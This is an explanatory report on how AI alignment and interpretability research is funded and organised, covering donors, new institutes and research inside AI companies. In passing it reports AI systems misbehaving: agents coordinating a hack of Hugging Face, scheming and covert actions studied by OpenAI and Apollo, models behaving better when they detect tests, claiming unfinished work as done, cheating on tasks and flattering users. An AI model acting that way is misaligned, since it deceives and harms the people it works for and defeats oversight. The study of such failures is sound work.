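# How alignment and interpretability research is organised and funded

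## What alignment research is, where it is done and who pays for it

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what their designers and users intend, including systems more capable than today's. Interpretability research is work on explaining a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Many people count it as a branch of alignment research, because a system is easier to correct when people can see why it acts as it does. For most of the field's history, a few private donors paid for nearly all the work outside companies. By late 2026, the largest donor expected to commit over a billion dollars in a single year. Researchers and funders disagree about which institutions should get the money, on what terms, and who should choose the problems.

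Popular chatbots are built on language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. To make such a model helpful, a company pays people to compare pairs of answers, trains a second model to predict which answer they will prefer, and adjusts the first model until its answers score well on that prediction. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, works reasonably well as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. When a model writes a proof or a program too long for them to check, an answer that only looks right can score as well as one that is right. Many alignment researchers are looking for methods that would still work when people can't check the answers. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes one attempt by LawZero, a nonprofit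 founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. LawZero is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The developers train the checker to pursue goals of its own as little as possible, which should make it less likely to deceive.

An experiment by researchers at Anthropic in 2024 is a good example of interpretability research. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers whose meanings nobody designed. The researchers trained a second, simpler network to rewrite the numbers inside one of the company's models, Claude 3 Sonnet, as a sum of a few patterns from a dictionary of millions. One pattern became active whenever the text or image concerned the Golden Gate Bridge. When they forced that pattern far above its usual strength, the model began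 to describe itself as the bridge. This showed that the pattern helps to cause the behaviour and does not just accompany it. Interpretability researchers would like to identify and control more serious behaviour in the same way, such as a model behaving well only while people are watching.

### Why markets and journals may supply too little of it

Companies have a commercial reason to do some of this work, since a model that ignores instructions sells badly. The rest may be underfunded. A method for keeping a very capable system under control would protect everyone, including competitors and people who never bought anything, but the firm that developed it would bear the whole cost. Economists call this a public good, and they generally expect private buyers to pay for less of it than society would want. Racing between companies makes the shortfall worse. Cari Tuna, who with her husband, the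 Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, is the field's largest donor, told Forbes India of "immense competitive pressure to push the technology forward as quickly as possible" and argued that managing the risks takes coordination across companies and countries.

Success is also hard to recognise. In a comment under *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, a July 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, one participant compared the field with cancer research. Clinical trials eventually show which cancer treatments work, so useful results survive even when funders spend badly. Alignment has no such test, so a large increase in funding could fill the field with work that is relevant only in name, and the people doing that work would then set the standards for the next round of grants. Others in the thread replied that even very wasteful research systems produce more than a few hundred well-coordinated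 people, and that alignment then had fewer researchers than linguistics. Those replies address how much money the field can absorb, but they don't offer a way to tell which work succeeds. Journal reviewers presumably face the same difficulty. They can check whether an experiment on a current model is sound, but they have far less evidence for judging whether its result will hold for later models. Researchers who need publications therefore have a reason to prefer problems whose answers can be measured now.

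The systems that matter most may not exist yet. UK AISI warns that methods which work on today's models may not hold up as systems become more capable and autonomous. Researchers therefore rely on proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models used to judge whether a method is likely to matter for later ones. A future system has no customers to pay for making it safe. This part of the argument is somewhat weaker now that current systems misbehave in expensive ways. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) mentions an incident in which OpenAI's agents coordinated a several-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such incidents give firms their own reason to pay for control, though they will probably fund fixes for failures that have already happened before theoretical work on future ones.

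### Four settings for the work

The companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, employ alignment researchers directly. These researchers can study a model before anyone outside the company sees it, and can change how the company trains it. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field on LessWrong, found that technical work had concentrated around a few players, with Anthropic the most connected. The drawback is that the researchers' employer also sells the models they study. OpenAI accepts part of this criticism. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that no single organisation can ensure that AI as capable as people is safe, and that some approaches can be pursued outside the companies.

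Independent nonprofits are research organisations that rely on grants. FAR.AI, founded in 2022, is fairly typical of the larger ones. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that it won commitments of over $30 million in 2025 and planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. FAR.AI says its variety of funders protects its independence. That variety has limits, since one of its main supporters is the AI Safety Fund, and Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among that fund's backers, alongside several philanthropies. Nonprofits also struggle to match the salaries companies pay.

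At universities, alignment researchers can hold long appointments and work with students and colleagues in other disciplines. UK AISI's grantees include the economists Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT, who with colleagues apply the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose outcomes follow a known probability distribution, which they hope would let people predict and steer the result. Neither project has to start with a company's unreleased model. Public agencies also pay for some university work. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists AI Forge, a programme of the American research agencies DARPA and NSF that offers US universities about $1.5 million per award, over one year, for research on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance.

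Government institutes are the newest setting for alignment research. UK AISI reports more than 100 technical staff, access to leading models before their release, and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. Few organisations outside the AI companies can see unreleased models. The institute spends much of its effort testing those models for the government, so its budget overstates what Britain spends on alignment.

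### How the money reaches researchers

A project grant pays for one specific piece of work with a beginning and an end. Grant sizes vary widely. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began giving grants at scale in 2026, offers up to $20,000 for small projects and takes five days on average to decide, according to Manifund.

In a request for proposals, the funder names the problems and researchers compete to work on them. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, ran one in 2026 with Google DeepMind and others on the safety of many interacting AI systems. It offered awards of up to $1 million over one or two years. UK AISI's Alignment Project ran a similar competition and chose its first 60 projects from more than 800 applications.

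Core funding supports an organisation or person for several years without specifying the projects. BlueDot's own main support is core funding of $25.6 million over three years from Coefficient Giving. With a conditional grant, the funder holds back part of the money until the recipient meets stated conditions. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes such a grant to a new institute, with a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on the institute's hiring success and computing needs.

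In regranting, the recipient of a grant passes part of it on to researchers it chooses. *FAR.AI Grant Program* describes a scheme with $12 million from Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. One recipient, Nicholas Tomlin at UC Berkeley, is trying to explain the decisions of programs that play chess and Go better than any human. FAR.AI considered only researchers whom established experts had nominated, because it lacked the staff to assess open applications. Regranting lets people closer to the research choose who is funded, but they may choose people they already know.

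### The field before 2024

The earliest organisations worked mostly on theory. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers studied mathematical questions about how an ideal reasoning agent would behave. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a wide audience. The work resembled philosophy partly because AI systems of the time were too weak to experiment on. *A genealogy of AI safety* classifies 67 percent of the field's events in 2005–2013 as foundations and strategy, compared with 6 percent in 2024–2026. Larger donors arrived in the mid-2010s. According to Forbes India, Tuna and Moskovitz gave $1 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, and in 2017 their foundation gave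 $30 million to OpenAI, then purely a nonprofit.

In February 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched its Future Fund, which made grants quickly and to many newcomers. FTX went bankrupt that November. *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, a July 2023 post, reported that grantmakers who had generally complained of too few good projects now said they had more good projects than money to fund them. Participants in the discussion recalled FTX grants that never arrived, and organisations afraid to spend the money they had received in case a court reclaimed it. One commenter counted over $70 million in AI safety grants from Open Philanthropy in 2022, spread over 53 awards, against about $5 million over 135 awards from the Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly backed individuals and small projects. The Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024 for a different reason.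 According to its own closing account, Oxford's philosophy faculty, which administered it, had frozen its hiring and fundraising since 2020 and then declined to renew its staff's contracts.

### The money since 2024

Coefficient Giving more than doubled its commitments between 2024 and 2025 and expects to nearly triple them in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. The British science and technology ministry planned a flat budget for UK AISI up to 2029/30, enough to maintain current operations (DSIT, 2025). HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) then announced another £120 million, twice the institute's planned annual budget, but did not state the period it covers.

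| Payer | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, expected or planned | What the sum covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $168m | $351m | over $1bn | Commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | Coefficient Giving |
| OpenAI Foundation | — | $0 | $250m | Estimate for its AI resilience programme | Manifund |
| Longview Philanthropy | under $30m | about $60m | $200m | Donors' money that it directs; the 2026 figure is a target | Manifund |
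| Macroscopic | — | $30m | up to $100m | The 2026 figure includes areas other than AI | Manifund |
| Astralis Foundation | — | — | about $100m | Pooled money from over a dozen donors | Manifund |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $41m | $35m | $64m | All causes, mostly AI | Manifund |
| Lightcone Commons | — | $0 | $45m | First round, partly with money from other funds | Manifund |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | — | about $15m | $40m | Estimates | Manifund |
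| Schmidt Sciences | — | $10m | $20m | AI safety only | Manifund |
| UK government, for UK AISI | — | £66m (2025/26) | £60m (2026/27) | Whole institute; excludes the extra £120m | DSIT |
| AI companies, own research | mostly unpublished | mostly unpublished | mostly unpublished | — | — |

No row covers only alignment or interpretability research. Coefficient Giving's total, for example, includes training programmes and computer security. A commitment can also cover several years. Redwood Research, a nonprofit known for work on controlling models that may be untrustworthy, is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Definitions also differ. Manifund puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 giving at $409 million because it adds up two public grant lists with a wider scope.

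The field's dependence on one donor has probably fallen less than the table suggests. On Manifund's figures, which count some money twice, Coefficient Giving supplied about 72 percent of the philanthropic total in 2025 and is expected to supply about 54 percent in 2026. Nearly all of that drop comes from including the OpenAI Foundation and Longview Philanthropy in the total. Without them, Coefficient Giving's 2026 share would be 71 percent. But the foundation had published no list of its resilience grants by 1 November 2026, and Longview has taken down the page with its $200 million target.

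Far less is recorded about what companies spend on their own alignment research. Their gifts to outsiders are easier to find, but small. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, and companies contributed a share of the AI Safety Fund's total of just over $10 million. By comparison, Tuna speaks of hundreds of billions of dollars going into making AI more capable.

Money may no longer be the main limit on alignment research. Coefficient Giving says its impact is limited mainly by its staff's time, and a typical grant now needs only one approval besides that of the grantmaker who investigated it. It approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who wants to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety, 12 days after their first conversation. Approving grants this quickly leaves more of the judgment to a few people, in a field with no agreed measure of success.

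### Four positions and what divides them

Some people want a large, well-paid institute, independent of the AI companies, where theorists and engineers can work together with substantial computing power. Those who favour research inside the companies argue that whoever trains the newest models can study them first and fix them before release. UK AISI and other funders set their own research agendas and run grant programmes to bring in mathematicians, economists and others who might otherwise never have chosen the subject. Some researchers want funders to let them decide what to study, arguing that nobody yet understands the problem well enough to set an agenda.

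Part of the disagreement is about facts, such as whether the important experiments need the newest models. If they do, universities and small nonprofits can do little of the central work, but they can do a great deal if theory or older models are enough. Funders should write requests for proposals if they can recognise a good agenda before the results come in; otherwise they would do better to give core funding to people they trust. It is also unclear how freely researchers can publish bad news about their employer's product. All of these choices depend on timelines, which are estimates of how long it will be until AI can do most or all of what human experts do. A programme that trains doctoral students makes sense if that is fifteen years away, but very little sense if it is three.

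A near-term use requirement is a funder's condition that research must help a present user or product within a few years. It would give funders something they can check. It would put the most pressure on interpretability researchers, who can already explain parts of a model's behaviour but still have to show what anyone can do with the explanations.

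## The case for a large independent institute

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant to date went to Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in June 2026 as Sequent. Its first staff came from UK AISI's alignment team, which had run the Alignment Project, and from Timaeus, a small nonprofit that uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to study how neural networks learn. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, was UK AISI's chief scientist and before that helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI and DeepMind. Daniel Murfet, who directed research at Timaeus, left a tenured post in pure mathematics to work there.

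### What the founders want to know in advance

Resolution's founders think that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, may arrive within a few years. They doubt that the companies' methods will give good grounds for confidence by then. Resolution calls the companies' approach, which is mostly to find failures and correct them, "essentially reactive", because the corrections work but nobody can tell when they will stop working. The founders want reasons to expect that good behaviour in situations people control, such as training and tests, will carry over to situations they don't, such as long projects out in the world.

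Irving gave an example from the board game Go in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which Reed recorded on 29 June 2026. If developers train a Go program only against an opponent of fixed strength, it learns moves that beat that opponent but then loses badly to a better player. People who grade the work of a system more capable than themselves are in the same position as the fixed-strength opponent.

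One proposed remedy is debate, in which two models argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges. Beth Barnes tested the idea at OpenAI by having people, instead of models, debate physics problems before a judge who did not know the answers. Some dishonest debaters won with plausible arguments so long and complicated that even the honest opponent, who was fairly sure there was a flaw, could not find it. Irving says there is still no good solution, and that any method in which models help to supervise models could run into the same problem.

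Resolution hopes to describe such obstacles mathematically and work out which training methods avoid them. One goal is an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that the chance of unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerably low level given enough training time and data. Mathematicians have proved such results for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks. The founders don't expect to do so either, so they plan to prove them under simplifying assumptions and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as they can. It's hard to say how much confidence the proofs would justify where real training still differs from the assumptions. The founders describe their own theories as toy ones and want experiments alongside every proof. The debate problem is a reason for caution, since Barnes found it by experiment, inside a company, and the theory came afterwards.

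### Why one organisation

One argument for a large institute is that separate research groups may have little time to learn from each other. If they share ideas every six months and superintelligence is two or three years away, they will do so only four to six times before it arrives, while colleagues in one building can share ideas that often in a week.

This matters because the founders expect partial successes to complement each other. Timaeus's research might show when in training an intervention would change a model's behaviour most, but it can't show what the behaviour should be, which research on supervising strong models might do. Or suppose debate is safe when both models play perfectly, but ordinary training never produces perfect play. Game theorists could identify the safe outcome, and learning theorists could find out whether training ever reaches it. Neither result would be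 worth much alone. If the founders are right, each group needs to achieve less because other groups cover what is missing from its work.

The founders' main evidence is their own experience. UK AISI's alignment team and Timaeus worked together before they merged, and Resolution gives that collaboration as a key reason for merging. The collaboration suggests that the two lines of research complement each other. But the researchers discovered this while they had different employers, so regular workshops or a shared office might provide a good part of the benefit at much lower cost. The founders would presumably reply that these arrangements are too slow. They may be right, but they don't estimate how much faster a merged group would be.

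The argument from shared costs is stronger. Companies now withhold some of their newest models from the public for long periods, and they may refuse access to outsiders whose computer security is weak. A large group could build that security once and use it for all its research, instead of ten small groups each paying for their own. The founders also want AI systems to do much of the proving and experimenting, which takes a great deal of computing. They think donors will fund that more readily at one organisation than at several small ones. They first aimed to raise $100 million to $150 million, and at least ten times as much later if the early work went well.

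Good security doesn't guarantee access, though. The founders acknowledge that a company may be unable to share a model if others have a say in who gets it. Security also conflicts with their plan to share their automation tools with smaller organisations, and they say it is unclear how the two will fit together.

The founders also argue that there was no large alignment organisation focused on theory, although they mention two smaller ones, ARC and Simplex, that are growing. None of the existing theory nonprofits had changed how companies build their largest models. That is a good reason to try something new, but it doesn't show that the earlier groups failed because they were small. Their theories may have had too little to do with real models, and a bigger institute could have the same problem. Irving blames part of the neglect on the companies' habits. He told 80,000 Hours that experiments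 have worked so well for so long in machine learning that people at the companies find it hard to do anything else. He says they now claim to want theory but still do hardly any.

### Many bets under one roof

Resolution set out to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. By early August 2026 it was approaching 30, according to a recruitment notice in *Open Thread 445* on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Growth like that can easily destroy what makes small research teams good, such as a clear focus and a leader with strong opinions. The founders therefore chose what they call a federated structure, in which a handful of research directors report to Irving but each have substantial autonomy over the direction, culture and hiring of their own area.

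The list of areas depends partly on which directors join. Irving's initial list included:

- learning theory
- the supervision of models stronger than their supervisors
- complexity theory, which studies how much computation different problems require
- personas, the fairly stable characters that models adopt
- agent foundations, the theory of ideal reasoning agents
- philosophy.

The founders say that every one of these bets could fail, but they are counting on at least one succeeding. Suppose, for illustration, that each of six areas has a one in ten chance of success. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47 percent. If all six succeed or fail together, it is only 10 percent. Working on six areas therefore helps far more if they rest on different assumptions. The outcomes are probably partly linked, because several things could make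 all six fail. Superintelligence could arrive before any area has produced much, or AI systems could prove bad at telling which theoretical work matters, which would undermine the plan to automate it.

Keeping the bets different may be difficult. The founders believe that safety research inside the companies has collapsed into too few approaches, and they admit that the same could happen to them. Irving has said he wouldn't move everything to one favourite area even if time looked very short, because each extra dollar of computing buys less progress than the one before, so the other areas would still deserve some. He also expects people to be arguing about timelines a week before somebody trains a superintelligent model, so it would never be clear when to make such a move. And he doesn't want his staff to fear losing their jobs overnight. These reasons are sensible, but they will keep the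 bets different only if Irving and his colleagues hold to them under pressure. The institute's August notice was for a chief operating officer whose work would include helping Irving decide how to divide money among the bets.

One encouraging sign that Resolution has not yet become uniform is that it hires people who express doubts about its work in public. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen introduced a group that includes Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni and will continue the kind of theory that MIRI pursued. He wrote that this work, like most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and he generally puts a higher priority on delaying the race towards it. He had also worried that Resolution's automation research might speed up AI in general, and he made clear that joining was not an endorsement of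 everything else done there. A harder test will come when one research area does visibly better than the others and its researchers want the others' funding.

Resolution is too new to judge by its research. Even later, it will be hard to tell when a bet has failed, because a theorist who has proved nothing useful can always ask for another year. The launch post gives no criteria for closing a research area.

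### What the grant rewards

The $160 million grant is nearly as large as everything Coefficient Giving committed to the field in 2024. The unconditional part, $108 million, already falls within the founders' first fundraising target. With that money secured, directors can hire and start work on uncertain problems without asking the funder to approve each project, but the funder has less leverage if the results are disappointing.

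The hiring and computing conditions on the other $52 million protect Coefficient Giving from paying for researchers who never arrive or computers that nobody uses. Neither condition concerns results, so Resolution could collect the full amount without proving a useful theorem. The hiring condition also gives its managers a reason to hire quickly in a field where good candidates are scarce. Research milestones might have been worse, since they would have given theorists a reason to pick problems they already knew how to solve. Resolution's announcement doesn't include the thresholds, so it's difficult to say how strong the pressure to grow is.

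The base also includes a small regranting budget, which Resolution plans to spend on good alignment research elsewhere and on infrastructure that the whole community uses. This sends a little money back to the kinds of groups Resolution may recruit from. The prospect of funding could also make some of them slower to criticise Resolution, though the budget's small size should limit that.

Coefficient Giving confirmed Resolution's grant only six weeks after the first conversation. It defends such speed by arguing that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more than money in two years. Fast decisions also let founders recruit good candidates before they commit elsewhere. But there was no institute to assess yet, so the funder must have relied heavily on its opinion of the founders and their plan. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now, and the founders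 hope to raise larger sums from several sources once they can show some success.

The computing budget will pay for AI systems that help with reasoning and for small and medium experiments. It will not pay for large training runs, so Resolution can test its ideas on models of modest size by itself but will need a company's help to test them on the largest ones.

### Staying outside the companies

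Joining an AI company would have given the founders access to its newest models, good security and a clear view of its training. They give two reasons for staying independent.

The first reason is that "we might need to yell". If their research turns up only obstacles, they think they can say so more loudly from outside. Irving has since said he put this badly, because it sounded like something they would do at the end. He wants Resolution to continually publish and celebrate both obstacles and successes. He points to complexity theory, where some of the most famous results show that certain kinds of proof cannot settle the field's central open problem. Researchers from a field like that may be less embarrassed by negative results than people with a product to release.

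Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, agrees with the organisation's founders. He wrote in his newsletter, *Import AI 461*, that organisations like this one can stay independent enough to raise the alarm if they think the companies are doing something dangerous. His support carries some weight because his own company would be a likely target, though it is easy for him to give it before the organisation has criticised Anthropic.

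The institute is also less independent when it needs things that only the companies have. Resolution wants access to their best models, and its chief operating officer's duties include building stronger partnerships with the companies. A company could end such a partnership after a paper it dislikes. Resolution's emphasis on theory gives it some protection, because that threat would matter less to someone working on a proof than to someone whose experiments need an unreleased model.

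The second reason is the pull towards uniformity. According to the founders, a researcher can join a company with a promise of freedom and still end up working on urgent problems with current models. This is their impression, although Irving and several colleagues have worked in or closely with such companies. Being outside a company removes the daily pressure of a product launch, but the belief that superintelligence is close could still push Resolution's own staff towards whatever looks most urgent.

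### The shortage of senior researchers

Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Resolution's founders say the field specifically lacks experienced researchers who could help found new organisations, and admit they may make the shortage worse by recruiting the same people as everyone else. Coefficient Giving is a funder and Resolution is an employer, so both would like more good candidates whatever the state of the field. Their claims are consistent with Irving's experience in government, where he found that UK AISI could hire talented junior people much more easily than senior ones.

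That makes UK AISI's loss a real drawback. Irving says he left for family reasons, but other members of the alignment team have moved to Resolution too, and AISI may find them hard to replace. Timaeus has also merged into Resolution. These researchers were already working on alignment, so the field gains only the difference between what they achieve together and what they would have achieved apart. Press coverage of a large new institute can easily give the impression that none of its work would have happened otherwise.

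Resolution pays well above what nonprofits and universities usually offer, although it can't match the shares that AI companies give their staff. Irving thinks many safety researchers should leave the companies for governments or nonprofits, because the companies already employ so many that one fewer would make little difference. If Resolution attracts those people, independent research will grow. If it mostly attracts people from smaller nonprofits, which can't match its pay, it will shift the shortage of researchers to those nonprofits.

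Resolution may also have to promote people early. MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts (Resolution)* describes projects that one of Resolution's co-founders might supervise through MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with mentors. One project is a management handbook for researchers who have never led a team.

The plan offers little to people at the start of their careers. The founders didn't intend to hire anyone who still needed substantial mentoring, and they acknowledge that this could reduce opportunities for younger researchers. It could also worsen the shortage they complain about. People mostly learn to choose good problems by working beside someone who already can, and an institute that gathers such people without taking trainees relies on experience that nobody is replacing. The founders could answer that training people for 2035 is pointless if superintelligence arrives in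 2029. But they also say that new ideas will become more valuable as AI takes over routine research, and that healthy fields get many of their new ideas when generations mix. Their position may be softening, since Gillen plans to hire interns and junior researchers later, and the MATS projects include launching or revamping a fellowship programme.

### Other new institutes

Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, is trying to get around the shortage by recruiting people who have never worked on alignment. He won the Fields Medal in July 2026 and announced that he would join OpenAI. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* reported that he considered an AI company the best place to work on safety. Jackson's *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit* reports that in September Tsimerman instead founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute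 (MAISI) with Andrew Critch of the University of California, Berkeley. MAISI will cooperate with OpenAI and other companies, so his change of plan is not a clear endorsement of independence from them.

MAISI will operate rather like a visiting programme in a mathematics department. Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, reports that it will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to attend seminars and join working groups. The first full semester begins in January 2027. When peer review would take too long, the professors will publish lecture notes or blog posts, according to Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*. Tsimerman says he would be thrilled if someone else solved the problem before the institute opened.

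MAISI's $10 million from Coefficient Giving is a sixteenth of Resolution's grant, and the institute is seeking more funding. It takes few people away from existing alignment groups, and a professor who finds the subject unpromising can presumably leave after a few months. But a semester is a short time to learn a new field and contribute to it, so much will depend on how many visitors continue afterwards. MAISI will also be a fairly cheap test of Irving's suspicion that so few first-rate theorists have tried alignment that some important ideas may be quite easy to find.

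The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), whose founders include the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, takes its method from cryptography. A cryptographer first defines exactly what an attacker must be unable to do, then tries to prove that anyone who could break the code could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is intractable. RESI wants to make AI "safe by design" in the same sense, with developers specifying safety properties in advance and analysing what their mechanisms guarantee before they release a system. The definition is the hard part, because nobody can say what it means for a superintelligent system to do what people intend as precisely as cryptographers can say what it means for a message to stay secret. RESI's founders have found such definitions before, which is a reason to back them, but secrecy may have been much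 easier to define.

LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, concentrates on its hypothesis-checking system. It therefore does not have to divide its money among rival ideas, but much of its work would lose its value if the design failed. Resolution lists "scientist AI", Bengio's name for this approach, among the areas it would like to pursue itself or share with other organisations.

These institutes already form a portfolio of bets, with separate leaders and employers. Their researchers will exchange ideas less often than colleagues in the same building would, which is the founders' main argument for a single organisation. But Resolution's main office is in Berkeley and MAISI will be in the same metropolitan area, so their researchers could meet every week.

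## The case for research inside AI companies

Resolution will need a company's help to test its ideas on the largest models, whereas the company's own employees can test theirs as part of the job. OpenAI argues that firms like it are uniquely placed to do alignment research that needs the newest models and a lot of computing power, and that much of this work should be closely tied to building and releasing models. It also makes its systems more capable gradually, on the theory that this reveals problems early and gives researchers real evidence about which safeguards work.

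### What employees can do that outsiders can't

If a new model starts to cheat on programming tasks, someone who can only use the finished product can describe the cheating and guess at the cause. An employee can compare copies of the model saved at different points in training, find roughly when the cheating began, change the data or the rewards, and train again. If the change works, engineers can use it in the next release. An outside group would have to publish its guess and hope that someone at the company tried it.

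OpenAI's recent agreements with outside groups give some idea of how large the gap in access is between outside researchers and those inside the company. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Two months later the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, which test models for dangerous behaviour, and with Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what these groups may receive if an assessment needs it, including saved copies of models, source code, training data and conversations with the researchers responsible.

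These terms still give outside researchers less than employment would. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, complaining that none of the four can read the company's internal messages. When approached by an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance, Apollo's staff must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such arrangements and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

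Outsiders also get much less time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the researchers acknowledged this problem too. The new assessments should be more thorough. According to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months.

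Outsiders may still find it easier to publish bad news. Apollo's agreement lets OpenAI ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. OpenAI's own staff once had less protection. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the company made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back their shares if they criticised it. Altman said that he hadn't known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company was changing its paperwork.

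### Research that reached a model

One of the better examples of company research is a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo on scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing something else. Nobody can measure a secret aim directly, so they counted covert actions, defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. They then trained versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read rules against scheming and reason about them before acting. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent in o4-mini. The experiment needed OpenAI because only OpenAI could retrain the models, although Apollo could help design the tests.

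The improvement may be smaller than it looks. Some serious failures remained, and the models may have behaved better partly because they recognised they were being tested. The results also depend on people being able to read and trust a model's written reasoning.

The retrained versions were experimental, but OpenAI made related changes to a model it released. It trained GPT-5 to state its limits or ask for clarification when a task was impossibly large or poorly specified, because earlier models sometimes claimed to have finished work they hadn't done. OpenAI says GPT-5 deceives people meaningfully less than its predecessors, though the company is judging its own product. The same summer, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal alignment tests on models the other had already released, and both published their results. Because the models were already available, outsiders with the same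 tests could have done much of this work.

Internal research can also delay a release. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra so that the model would meet its safety standards. Outside researchers could have recommended a delay but had no power to impose one.

Interpretability research has achieved less so far. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described an exercise in April 2025 in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams tried to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. But unlike researchers auditing an ordinary new model, the teams knew there was a flaw to find, and somebody could tell them whether they had found it. It's also unclear how many teams would have failed without the tools.

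In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei admits that a gap remains between the theory and its practical value. He hopes for something like a brain scan that would reveal lying, power-seeking and other problems in the best models. Anthropic aims for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027, but Amodei himself bets more cautiously on a sophisticated and reliable scan within five to ten years. He also thinks AI comparable to a "country of geniuses" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, so by his own estimates the scan may come too late.

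### How a company chooses problems

An alignment team in a company has to compete for computing power with the people training the next model. Kahn reports that at OpenAI in 2023 and 2024, managers reviewed each team's share every quarter. Teams could ask for more between reviews, and senior executives decided whether to grant it.

Inside an AI company, work on problems that block the next release has a large advantage in getting funded. If a model due out next month deletes users' files, everybody can see the failure, and it has to be fixed before launch. A researcher studying how people will supervise future models has no deadline and often no failure to point to. Managers could take both problems seriously and still choose to fund the first one every quarter.

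A company can also keep to a launch date despite a worry that nobody can make precise. In April 2025 an update to ChatGPT made it flatter users extravagantly and urge them to act on impulse. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* recounts that OpenAI's expert testers had felt something was off before the release, but the extent of the problem only became clear from users' reports. Goodfire thinks interpretability tools might have helped the testers trace their unease to a specific change in the model. Goodfire sells such tools, so it has an interest in this view, but the testers clearly could have used better evidence.

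Some insiders think the pressure to release affects even the work meant to make releases safe. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI published with its major launches, resigned in October 2026. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, quotes a statement in which Robinson wrote that the companies aren't being nearly careful enough and that better rules won't be sufficient without a change of culture. The following month California sued OpenAI, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general accused it of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Robinson's view deserves more weight than the allegations in the lawsuit because he worked on the reports himself, although people who resign in protest are not a fair sample of a company's staff.

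### The Superalignment team

OpenAI once tried to protect long-term research from these pressures. In July 2023 it created a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a four-year goal of solving the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and stated that existing techniques, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, would not be enough. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on a vast scale. The researchers would test their methods by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether the methods detected them.

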